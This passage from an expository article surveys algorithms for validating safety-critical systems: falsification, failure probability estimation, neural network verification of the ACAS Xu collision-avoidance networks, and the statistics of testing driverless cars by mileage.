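# Validating safety-critical systems: algorithms for finding failures and estimating their probability

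## What validation asks and how it differs from verification

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or destroy property, such as an airliner's collision avoidance system or the software that drives an automated car. Validation means finding out whether such a system will behave safely where it has to operate. Verification means showing that the system meets a stated requirement, in the strongest case by mathematical proof. Engineers have long done both through design reviews, safety analysis and prototype tests. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) accept that these methods remain necessary but argue that they do not scale to the next generation of cyber-physical systems. These are machines, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in which software and hardware interact over time. Many now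 contain machine-learned components whose safety properties engineers may not understand well.

One response has been to use algorithms that run the complete system in a simulator, search for the circumstances in which it fails, and estimate how often those circumstances arise. Simulation is partly a necessity, because road or flight tests can be too dangerous during development. Failures are also too rare for physical testing to reveal, according to the premise of *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, research from Stanford University. They are rare in simulation too. Mykel Kochenderfer, a Stanford professor whose early work led to the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X, said in Stanford University's *Advancing responsible AI in high-stakes environments* (2025) that testers often run a great many simulations before they see one failure, and that they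 need many failures to tell the different kinds apart and estimate a probability. What counts as a failure depends on the application. In aviation it is a collision, while for a chat program it might be detailed instructions for making a bomb.

### Boehm's two questions

Software engineers usually distinguish verification from validation with two questions: "Are we building the product right?" for verification, and "Are we building the right product?" for validation. Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College tentatively attribute the questions to Barry Boehm, a software engineer who wrote about both activities in *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979).

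*Product Validation*, part of NASA's systems engineering guidance, describes verification and validation in wording close to Boehm's. Verification provides objective evidence that the product meets every "shall" statement in its requirements document. Validation is done for customers and users, to ensure that the system functions as they expect in its intended environment. Engineers can validate models in each phase of development, not only finished products, and NASA encourages them to do so early, while changing direction is still affordable.

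Pezze and Young, writing on software testing, distinguish verification from validation by what the engineer compares. In verification, the engineer compares two descriptions, such as a design and a specification, while in validation the engineer compares a description, or the running system, with people's actual needs.

An invented example shows how a product can pass verification but fail validation. An automated car drives at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry. Its camera takes an image every half second, or every 10 metres, and the lorry comes into range at 70 metres. The designers require two detections in a row before the car brakes, so that it does not brake for shadows. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the image at 30 metres is the last that can prevent a collision. Suppose the camera detects the lorry at 70, 50 and 30 metres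 but misses it at 60 and 40. The car does not get two detections in a row in time to stop, and it hits the lorry. The software passes verification because it meets its requirement, but the product fails validation because meeting that requirement did not prevent the collision.

The textbook chapter *Verification and Validation (V&V)* criticizes how the word "requirements" is used in cases like this. The car violated its requirements if the word means the actual need, but fulfilled them if it means the written requirements specification, as it does for many engineers. Under the second meaning, the profession has no word for what went wrong.

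### Conflicting usage

The same chapter quotes definitions from international standards, and they do not match Boehm's questions. Under IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, validation means demonstrating that the system meets its safety requirements specification in all respects. Pezze and Young would call that verification. IEC 60050, a vocabulary of electrical engineering, is closer to NASA's definition. It defines validation as confirming that a product fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use, and the conditions of use may be real or simulated.

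Simulation specialists apply both "verification" and "validation" to the simulator. Balci (1998) describes model verification as building the model right and model validation as building the right model. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, in a 1998 definition that UCLouvain reproduces, defines validation as the process of determining how accurately a model represents the real world. This sense also matters when validating a safety-critical system, because a test in an inaccurate simulator is weak evidence about a car. Sofge, Sustersic and colleagues (2025) address much the same problem in *Verification of Autonomous Systems*, but use "verification" for the assurance that an autonomous system needs. According to the Harvey Mudd slides, the terminology "is not standardized", and one finding in Carnegie Mellon University's slides, *Verification and Validation in Artificial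 Intelligence* (2018), is that the field still needs "some definitional work".

People who write about algorithms use the terms more narrowly. Corso and colleagues define formal verification as proving that a system is safe under all disturbances, where a disturbance is an uncertain input from the system's surroundings, such as sensor noise or another driver's manoeuvre. They define safety validation as investigating whether the system keeps to a safety property in its operating domain. They say that many of their algorithms serve both purposes, and that they chose "validation" to emphasise tests of full-scale prototypes in simulated operating environments. Checking simulated runs against a formal specification is verification by Pezze and Young's criterion, but the attempt to put the whole system into something like the real world brings it closer to validation.

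The braking car fits this usage. It is impossible to prove that the car always stops, because alternating detections and misses provide a counterexample. But it can be proved that the car stops whenever the camera misses at most once in the five looks, because at least two detections must then be consecutive. That proof holds for every disturbance the assumption allows. It does not establish whether cameras on real roads miss at most once, which is an empirical question.

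### The formal problem

In Corso and colleagues' formulation, the system under test, $\mathcal{M}$, is the controller, software or model whose safety is in question, and the environment, $\mathcal{E}$, is everything it interacts with. At each time step $t$ the environment introduces a disturbance $x_t$, and the sequence of disturbances over one run is a trajectory $\mathbf{x}$. The disturbance model $p(\mathbf{x})$ gives the likelihood of each trajectory in real operation. Engineers build this model from data or expert knowledge. Its values are probabilities when the disturbances are discrete and probability densities when they are continuous, like the strength of a gust. With the system and environment held fixed, only the disturbances can change the course of a run, so a function $f$ maps them to a trajectory of states, $\mathbf{s} = f(\mathbf{x})$. The specification $\psi$ states precisely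 what must or must not happen, and a run that violates it, written $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$, is a failure.

In the example, $\mathcal{M}$ is the braking software, and $\mathcal{E}$ contains the road, the lorry and the camera. Each $x_t$ is either a detection or a miss. The specification is that the distance to the lorry stays above zero. In the disturbance model, each $x_t$ is a miss with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

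Three tasks follow. Falsification is the search for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

Most likely failure analysis is the search for the failure with the highest likelihood under the disturbance model:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi .$$

Failure probability estimation is the attempt to compute the chance that a run drawn from the disturbance model is a failure:

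$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim p}\big[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the failure rate.

Five looks with two outcomes each give 32 possible trajectories. The car crashes in the 13 that contain no two detections in a row:

| Detections in five looks | Trajectories that end in a crash | Likelihood of each | Likelihood together |
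|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.00009 | 0.00045 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.00081 | 0.00486 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.00729 | 0.00729 |
| All | 13 | | 0.01261 |

Any of the 13 failures solves the falsification problem. A search that makes the disturbances as bad as possible will return five misses, which happens once in 100,000 approaches. The most likely failure is the earlier alternating pattern of three detections and two misses, which happens about once in 137 approaches. The failure probability is 0.0126, or one crash in about 79 approaches, and the most likely failure accounts for 58 per cent of it.

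An engineer would act differently on these answers. Five misses suggest a camera problem, while the alternating pattern points to the braking rule, which discards a good detection whenever a miss follows it. Suppose the designers let the car brake after two detections in any three successive looks. Nine failing trajectories would remain, and the failure probability would fall to 0.0029, less than a quarter of its previous value, though the car would also brake more often for shadows. Falsification would not reveal this improvement, because the search that returned five misses before the repair would return five misses after it.

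The answers also differ in how much they depend on the disturbance model. Under the original rule, if a low sun blinds the camera throughout one approach in a hundred, misses are no longer independent. Five misses in a row become the most likely failure, at about 0.010, and the failure probability rises to 0.022. The alternating pattern remains a valid counterexample. This is why Kochenderfer warned in the Stanford University interview that a model that is too coarse or unrealistic may lead one to "grossly underestimate or overestimate" the safety of a system. A tester who assumed independent misses could run a billion simulations and get a precise but wrong estimate of the failure probability.

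### Black boxes, and properties that a test can refute

We could list the failures in the braking example without running a simulation because the rule was known and short. This is white-box analysis, in which the analyst can describe the system analytically or in a formal language and reason about its internals. With a black-box system, the analyst can run and observe the system but does not use its internals, because they are unknown or too complex to reason about. Grey-box systems lie between the two.

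Corso and colleagues note that analysts can verify some properties of a small neural network from its weights, but a network with millions or billions of parameters is generally too large for such techniques, so testers have to treat it as a black box even when they have all its weights. Stanford AI Lab describes switching from verification to black-box testing as giving up formal guarantees for scalability. SEBoK's *System Validation*, from an online reference work on systems engineering, pairs verification with the "glass box" and validation with the black box, but adds that the pairing may vary with context. For example, a tester can verify a narrow requirement by running a component without seeing inside it, and an engineer who validates a car may well read its source code.

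Without access to a system's internals, it is very hard to show that no failure exists. Five looks give only 32 trajectories, which can all be tried, but a hundred looks give about $10^{30}$. Black-box methods therefore aim to find failures quickly. If none turns up, further sampling raises confidence but does not prove that none exists. Sometimes the environment is a black box too, for privacy reasons or because the simulator does not expose its state. This rules out any algorithm that requires the other cars' positions partway through a run.

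The kind of property matters as much as the kind of access. A safety property is a statement that some bad event never happens, so one run in which it happens refutes it. In one of the survey's examples, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment. A liveness property is a statement that some good event eventually happens, for instance that the car drives on at some point after the lorry has gone. No finite simulation can refute this, since the car might still move after the simulation stops, so proving a violation requires a formal argument. Testers can often avoid the problem by setting a deadline. In another of the survey's examples, a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. A 100-second run is enough to check this, and Corso and colleagues count it as a safety property.

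### The survey as a map of methods

Corso and colleagues divide the algorithms into four families, according to the information they use, what they require of the simulator and the task they suit. Most of the algorithms use a cost function, whose value falls as a run becomes less safe. For collisions, this is often the closest distance between two vehicles. For a specification written in formal logic, it is usually the robustness, which measures how far a trajectory is from violating the specification and is negative if the trajectory violates it.

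Black-box optimisation treats a complete disturbance trajectory as one point in a large space and searches for the point with the lowest objective value. It requires the least from the simulator, which only has to return one number per run, and several general-purpose optimisers work without modification. But the space grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Path planning algorithms, which come from robotics, grow a tree of partial runs from the initial state towards a set of failure states and reuse the segments they have already simulated. This can be efficient in high-dimensional state spaces, but the simulator must be able to replay a segment exactly or start from a chosen state. Most planners also do not naturally handle randomness outside the tester's control.

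Reinforcement learning uses trial and error, with a reward for dangerous outcomes, to learn a policy, which is a rule that picks the next disturbance from the current state. It handles randomness and long runs, but it can need many simulations, and its training is sometimes brittle. Importance sampling, the usual tool for estimating the probability of rare failures, draws tests from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects the estimate for the change in distribution.

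If a search finds no failures, the tester has to decide when to stop. One option is to stop once the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold with high confidence. Where failures are extremely improbable, or no disturbance model exists, testers can measure how well their tests fill the space of disturbance trajectories. One such measure is dispersion, the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. Testers can also measure coverage of the states the simulation reaches. Many states may be unreachable, which keeps coverage well below 100 per cent, so testers can stop when additional tests no longer raise it. All these measures depend on which disturbances were included. In the braking example, a tester can run all 32 trajectories and achieve complete coverage without learning anything about a wet road on which the car needs 40 metres to stop.

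### The textbooks, and whether this is a discipline

*Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, gathers these methods into a textbook. It is not yet in print. A bookseller lists the 442-page MIT Press book for about 10 November 2026, and the textbook series website of Kochenderfer, Wheeler and colleagues lists it as a preview. A free electronic version has been available since 2025. According to Penguin Random House's description, the book begins with how to formulate validation problems, moves on to falsification and failure probability estimation by sampling, and then covers formal methods for reachability analysis (computing every state a system could reach), explainability, and runtime monitoring (watching a system for trouble while it operates). The related Stanford course, *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, has a similar range and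 also covers fitting and validating the models that the other methods depend on.

"Validation" has a wider meaning in this book than in the survey, although Corso, Moss and Kochenderfer worked on both. The survey excluded formal verification from its scope, whereas the book includes methods that compute guarantees as one part of validation. *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 talk at the programming conference JuliaCon, illustrates this wider meaning. Its example was two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that observation errors can mislead. For this one encounter, the plan was to specify the safety property, search for rare failures, estimate their probability, and compute the set of reachable states under bounded noise.

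Other books divide the subject differently. Sayan Mitra's textbook *Verifying Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) covers driverless cars, spacecraft and air traffic management under verification. According to the publisher's synopsis in Blackwell's listing, the aim is to establish whether a system meets a set of requirements, and the book offers a unified mathematical framework for modelling and analysis. The table of contents in Kriso's listing places testing beside verification in the opening chapter, before the mathematics of automata, which are formal models of how a system moves between states. Jérôme Morio and Mathieu Balesdent's *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities in Complex Aerospace and Other Systems* is about failure probability, as its title indicates.

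The methods now grouped under validation are arguably not new. Nierstrasz's 2010 university lecture *Software Validation* already covered reliability and black-box, white-box and statistical testing. The main limitation of testing was known even earlier. *Verification and Validation (V&V)* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's 1969 observation that testing shows the presence of bugs, not their absence. It also cites Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini's 1993 point that confirming the most demanding reliability targets would take an impractical amount of testing. The optimisers in the survey are also mostly general-purpose tools.

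The opposing argument is based more on the problem than on the tools. Automated cars and aircraft interact with their surroundings step by step, so a failure is a sequence of events, and the number of possible sequences becomes enormous. Safety properties concern both the system and its environment, so testers have to examine the two together. Mature systems fail so rarely that simply repeating tests is wasteful. Kochenderfer argues that the AI community has concentrated on building systems and given relatively little attention to evaluating them rigorously before deployment.

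The sceptic seems to be right about the ingredients, but the textbook offers a common formulation of them. The braking example suggests that this has some value, because a proof under stated assumptions, a search for the likeliest crash and an estimate of the crash rate all concern the same $f$, $p$ and $\psi$, so an engineer can check one against another. Whether that makes a discipline or a good course is mostly a matter of taste. The choice of name is more debatable. Once somebody has fixed the specification and the disturbance model, the algorithms work on a question that Boehm would have recognised as verification. People face the question of whether they are building the right product when they choose the specification and the disturbance model, and for that they need evidence from outside the simulator. Kochenderfer gives the example of Waymo, the driverless taxi company, which began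 with limited deployment in places such as San Francisco. Developers can use what they learn from such a start to revise their simulation models before they expand to other areas.

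## A neural network for aircraft collision avoidance: what the proofs covered

It was easy to prove that the braking car stops when its camera misses at most one look, because its software followed a short written rule. A neural network instead computes its outputs from thousands of numbers fixed during training, and its inputs vary continuously, so a tester cannot try every input. Researchers have still put much effort into proofs about one safety-critical example, the prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system.

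ACAS Xu advises a drone whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Its developers computed a score for each possible advisory over a grid of positions, headings and speeds, and stored the scores in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified avionics. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined an early prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). It has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the intruder's bearing and relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and for weak and strong turns to the left and right, at 1.5 and 3 degrees per second.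 The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

### Proof by splitting cases

Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers of 50. A unit adds up weighted values from the layer before it and applies the rectified linear function, or ReLU, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative sum with zero. ReLU makes proof difficult. If an analyst knew which units were active (a positive sum) and which were inactive, the network would reduce to linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, could decide whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, combinations of active and inactive units. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that solves every instance quickly.

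Their program, Reluplex, puts off choosing between the cases. The user specifies the input ranges and the output that would violate the property, and the program looks for an input that fits both. It treats the sum entering a unit and the value leaving it as separate variables, which may temporarily break the unit's rule for computing one from the other. It adjusts variables until all of them are within their ranges, then repairs the units whose rule is broken, which may push other variables out of range again. It splits the problem into one case where a unit is active and one where it is inactive only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps narrowing the range of each variable, and a unit whose sum can only be positive needs no split. A solution to any case is a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, no violating input exists and the property holds.

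A network with one input $x$ and two hidden units is enough to show a split:

$$y = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1 when $x$ lies between −1 and 1. If the first unit is active, $x$ is at least 0, the second unit contributes nothing, and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If the first unit is inactive, $x$ is at most 0 and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The property therefore holds, and splitting on one unit settles both. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the units often settled all the others.

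Katz and colleagues checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held on 41, no answer on 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Refuted on 35, held on 1 | 23 hours |
| 3. Close intruder, head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 hours |
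| 4. Close intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | Refuted | 11 hours |
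| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 hours |

For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex also refuted property 2, but the researchers decided that the networks were acceptable and the property was flawed. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so a drone that is already turning may keep turning even when the intruder is far away.

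### Where neural network verification stands

Provers have become much faster. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that included the ten ACAS Xu properties as 186 separate problems. The properties originally took from seconds to days to solve, and some runs never finished. The 2025 entrants had 116 seconds per problem. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, scored 1,566.9 out of a possible 1,600 across the 16 main benchmarks. The best tools now work in much the same way. They compute linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor. When the bounds are too loose, they split the problem into cases.

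The networks have also grown. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters, while the largest network in the 2025 contest, an image classifier, had 138 million. But size alone is a poor measure of progress, because it doesn't show how wide a range of inputs each problem covers. Some of the problems for the image classifier allow a change to only a single pixel. Another benchmark tests whether an indoor object recogniser with up to 7.4 million parameters gives the same answer when the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. Several ACAS Xu properties, by contrast, cover a large part of the situations the system can encounter.

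Architecture also affects how hard a network is to verify. The vision transformers in the contest have only two or three layers because their designers shrank them to make verification feasible, but they still seem to be hard. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists a solving time for only one tool on some of the vision transformer problems.

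### From the network's outputs to the flight

A network could satisfy property 3 even if the drone had a near mid-air collision every time the property applied. The property applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, with the drone's speed at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. If they are at the same altitude, they will be within 500 feet of each other in less than a second, and a turn of 3 degrees per second cannot prevent it. To avoid the collision, the network would have to give the right advisory much earlier.

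Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call properties of this kind sanity checks. They are open-loop properties, which concern a single pass from inputs to outputs. In closed-loop operation, the advisory changes the drone's course, and the new positions become the next inputs. Researchers still treat open-loop and closed-loop behaviour as separate problems. Sasaki (2026) describes the neural network category of another competition, ARCH-COMP, as complementary to VNN-COMP because it tests closed-loop behaviour.

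Reachability analysis is a way to prove closed-loop properties. The analyst starts with a set of possible states, computes every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. If none of these states is unsafe, no encounter that starts in the initial set can end in a collision. Computing the exact set of reachable states is usually too hard, so analysts compute an over-approximation, a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is still proven safe, but any unsafe state it does contain may be a false alarm, because the system might never reach that state.

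Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of over-approximation, shows how false alarms arise. It replaces each number with a range and computes with the ends of the ranges:

$$[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c].$$

Suppose $x$ lies in $[0, 1]$ and the system computes $x - x$, which is always 0. Interval arithmetic gives $[0,1] - [0,1] = [-1, 1]$, because it treats the two terms as independent. If outputs above 0.5 are unsafe, the analysis raises an alarm about a state that cannot occur. Splitting the range into $[0, 0.5]$ and $[0.5, 1]$ removes the alarm, because each half gives $[-0.5, 0.5]$. But splitting each of five inputs into ten pieces produces 100,000 combinations, and this growth is the main reason these methods scale badly.

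### Proofs about whole encounters

Julian and Kochenderfer applied reachability analysis to two systems of their own, because parts of the ACAS X family were not public. One advises climbs and descents, like ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, and the other advises turns, like ACAS Xu. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory that the networks could give anywhere in a cell. They assumed that each of these advisories might occur at any point in the cell, computed the region the aircraft could be in a second later, and marked every cell that this region touched. They began with intruders at the edge of sensor range and repeated the process until the set of marked cells stopped changing, so if the set contained no near mid-air collision by then, it never would.

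Both systems passed under suitable assumptions. The climbing and descending system was safe against an intruder in level flight, even when the aircraft's vertical acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. At 6 feet per second squared, the marked cells included a collision, which might have been a false alarm. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the pilot a three-second delay, collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the earlier advice. A rule against a second reversal removed these collisions. Finding this weakness in the design and a remedy is useful even to someone who doubts the final proof.

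The turning system was harder to analyse, needing 74.1 million cells and 227 processor-hours even with the two aircraft's speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second. Dividing each speed range into ten bands would multiply the number of cells by a hundred. The proof also assumed that the intruder flew straight and that the aircraft followed each advised turn rate exactly. Relaxing these assumptions slightly made a collision reachable. Retrained networks tolerated deviations of 0.2 degrees per second but issued alerts more often. The proof failed with position errors of up to 5 per cent, and initial attempts with two equally fast aircraft also failed.

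### Collisions in the early prototype

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 networks themselves over the full range of speeds. They assumed conditions easier than real flight, in which the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the drone carries out each advisory exactly and immediately. Any failure under these conditions therefore cannot be due to sensor noise or a slow response to advisories.

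Bak and Tran avoided most of the difficulty of reasoning about neural networks by rounding the aircraft's positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the network receives them. A finite grid has finitely many inputs, so it is enough to run the network on each one that matters. They then worked backwards from all possible collisions, which they divided into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, they found the states one second earlier that could have led to it, and repeated this step until there were no predecessors left or the intruder was outside the system's range. This calculation is exact for the rounded system. A collision might still be an artefact of rounding, so they replayed it in the original system and used a finer grid if it did not recur.

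The first collisions appeared within a minute, and the original system collided too. In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow drone, and the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but too late. In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder comes from behind and the drone is already moving away from its path, but the system turns the drone back into it. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. These bearings are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

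The tail-chase case is also relevant to interpreting collision rates. Testers often judge a collision avoidance system by how much it reduces the number of near mid-air collisions over many simulations. A system can do well by this measure and still cause some collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran did obtain a proof for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. It required 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a machine with 128 virtual processors. But 1,000 feet per second is about 680 miles per hour, faster than most drones fly, and the proof covers only the system with rounding. It also checks for collisions only once a second, and two fast aircraft can cross the danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran outlined an extension to continuous time but did not carry it out. When they lowered the drone's speed to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they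 found a collision in the original system at 964.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. The answer is 1, but a computer that works from left to right in double precision gets 0, because it rounds $2^{53} + 1$ to $2^{53}$. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two processors that add in different orders.

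Katz and colleagues acknowledged that their own tool, Reluplex, has this problem. It uses floating-point numbers because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. It checks from time to time that the accumulated error is small, but this does not guarantee a correct result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited floating-point error to find inputs that contradicted a verifier's claim that a network was robust. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

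The organisers of VNN-COMP 2025 found that some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another, so they scored the contest twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. The tool CORA had 2 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample under the strict rule and 20 under the tolerant one, while α,β-CROWN had none under either. Differences between machines affect Bak and Tran's method less because it runs the network instead of reasoning about its layers, but the drone's processor would still have to produce the same advisories as their computer.

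A rounding error of a millionth in an advisory's score will rarely matter in flight unless two advisories have almost equal scores. An analyst can guard against that case by proving the property with a margin, so rounding error seems to be a reason to demand more careful proofs rather than to give them up.

### What sampling cannot exclude

Although the proofs had many conditions, simulation would not have been an adequate substitute. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters under the same ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulations produced about 17 collisions on average. With changing vertical separation, the same number produced an average of 0.07. In the same-altitude collisions found by sampling, the drone never flew faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 882. A tester with only the simulations might reasonably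 have concluded that a drone flying at 600 feet per second was safe.

One entrant in VNN-COMP 2025, SobolBox, samples a network's inputs and refines the most extreme results, and it may report that a property holds without having proved it. Under the strict rule, 55 of its answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, compared with seven for all the other tools combined.

A proof excludes every failure in the class it covers, including those too rare for any sample to contain. This is a real advantage, but it does not show that the excluded failures mattered. Bak and Tran drew their encounters uniformly from the operating range and not from real traffic, so 17 in 1.5 million is not a collision rate, and the encounter at 964 feet per second may hardly ever occur. The value of each proof also depends on its assumptions:

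| Proof | What it excludes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, property 3 | "Clear of conflict" for a close, head-on intruder, on 42 networks | Inputs in the stated ranges; harmless rounding errors in the prover |
| Julian and Kochenderfer, climbs and descents | Near mid-air collisions | Level intruder; acceleration within 5 feet per second squared of the expected value; no pilot delay; accurate sensors |
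| Julian and Kochenderfer, turns | Near mid-air collisions | Speeds of exactly 200 and 185 feet per second; straight-flying intruder; exact turn rates; no pilot delay; accurate sensors |
| Bak and Tran | Near mid-air collisions at one-second checks | Drone at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second; rounded inputs; straight-flying intruder at constant speed; exact, immediate turns; perfect sensors |

None of the three proofs about flight covers an intruder that manoeuvres freely. Analysts can widen the assumptions to include such an intruder, but beyond some point no proof exists, because an intruder as fast and agile as the drone can chase it into a collision.

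## Driverless cars on public roads: counting failures directly

The proofs about collision avoidance depended on assumptions about the intruder, the sensors and the aircraft's turns. An engineer can avoid many such assumptions by running the finished system in its real surroundings and counting how often it fails. Driverless taxis now make this possible on a large scale. Waymo's cars had driven 200 million miles with nobody at the wheel by February 2026, according to company figures quoted in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). That is enough to measure the cars' overall crash rate, but not their rate of fatal crashes.

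### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, the tester finds the $n$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ when $p$ is small. For the braking car, which crashes in 0.0126 of its approaches, $n$ is 237. The 95 per cent is not the probability that the system is safe. It means that a system with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would produce such a clean record at most one time in twenty.

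In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this calculation to driving, treating each mile as a run. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for injuries. At 50 per cent confidence, which the car industry sometimes accepts for components, the cars would need to drive 64 million miles without a death.

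Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, made a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which had one crash involving death or serious injury per 134 million miles. They arrived at 401 million miles without such a crash, and called even this figure optimistic because it assumes that the test driving is representative and that crashes occur at random and independently.

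A safe fleet may also fail the test. Cars five times safer than human drivers would still average 0.6 deaths in 275 million miles, giving them only a 55 per cent chance of finishing without a death. After one death the requirement rises to 435 million miles, and after two to 578 million.

Aviation's targets are much harder to confirm. For a system allowed one failure in a billion hours, the formula gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years of testing on one aircraft, which supports Littlewood and Strigini's objection to such targets. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers an even stricter target of a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Butler and Finelli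 add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten units at once.

### Measuring a rate

A clean record only puts a ceiling on the failure rate. To measure the rate, the tester can use direct sampling, which means running the system under real conditions, or in simulations drawn from the disturbance model, and dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. Each run counts as 1 or 0 and has variance $p(1-p)$, so the average of $n$ runs has variance $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ gives the relative error:

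$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pn}} .$$

When $p$ is small, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{pn}$, where $pn$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10 per cent therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. The braking car would produce that many in 7,830 approaches, but a system that fails once in a million runs would need 100 million runs. Importance sampling and related methods can reach the same accuracy with far fewer simulations.

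Kalra and Paddock wanted to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which requires observing 96 deaths. At the human rate, their fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent improvement on human drivers.

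The choice of bound can also change the answer enormously. For $p = 10^{-6}$, the exact binomial calculation requires about 3 million clean runs. Hoeffding's inequality is a more general bound on the gap between the estimate $\hat{p}$ and the true rate:

$$P\big(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

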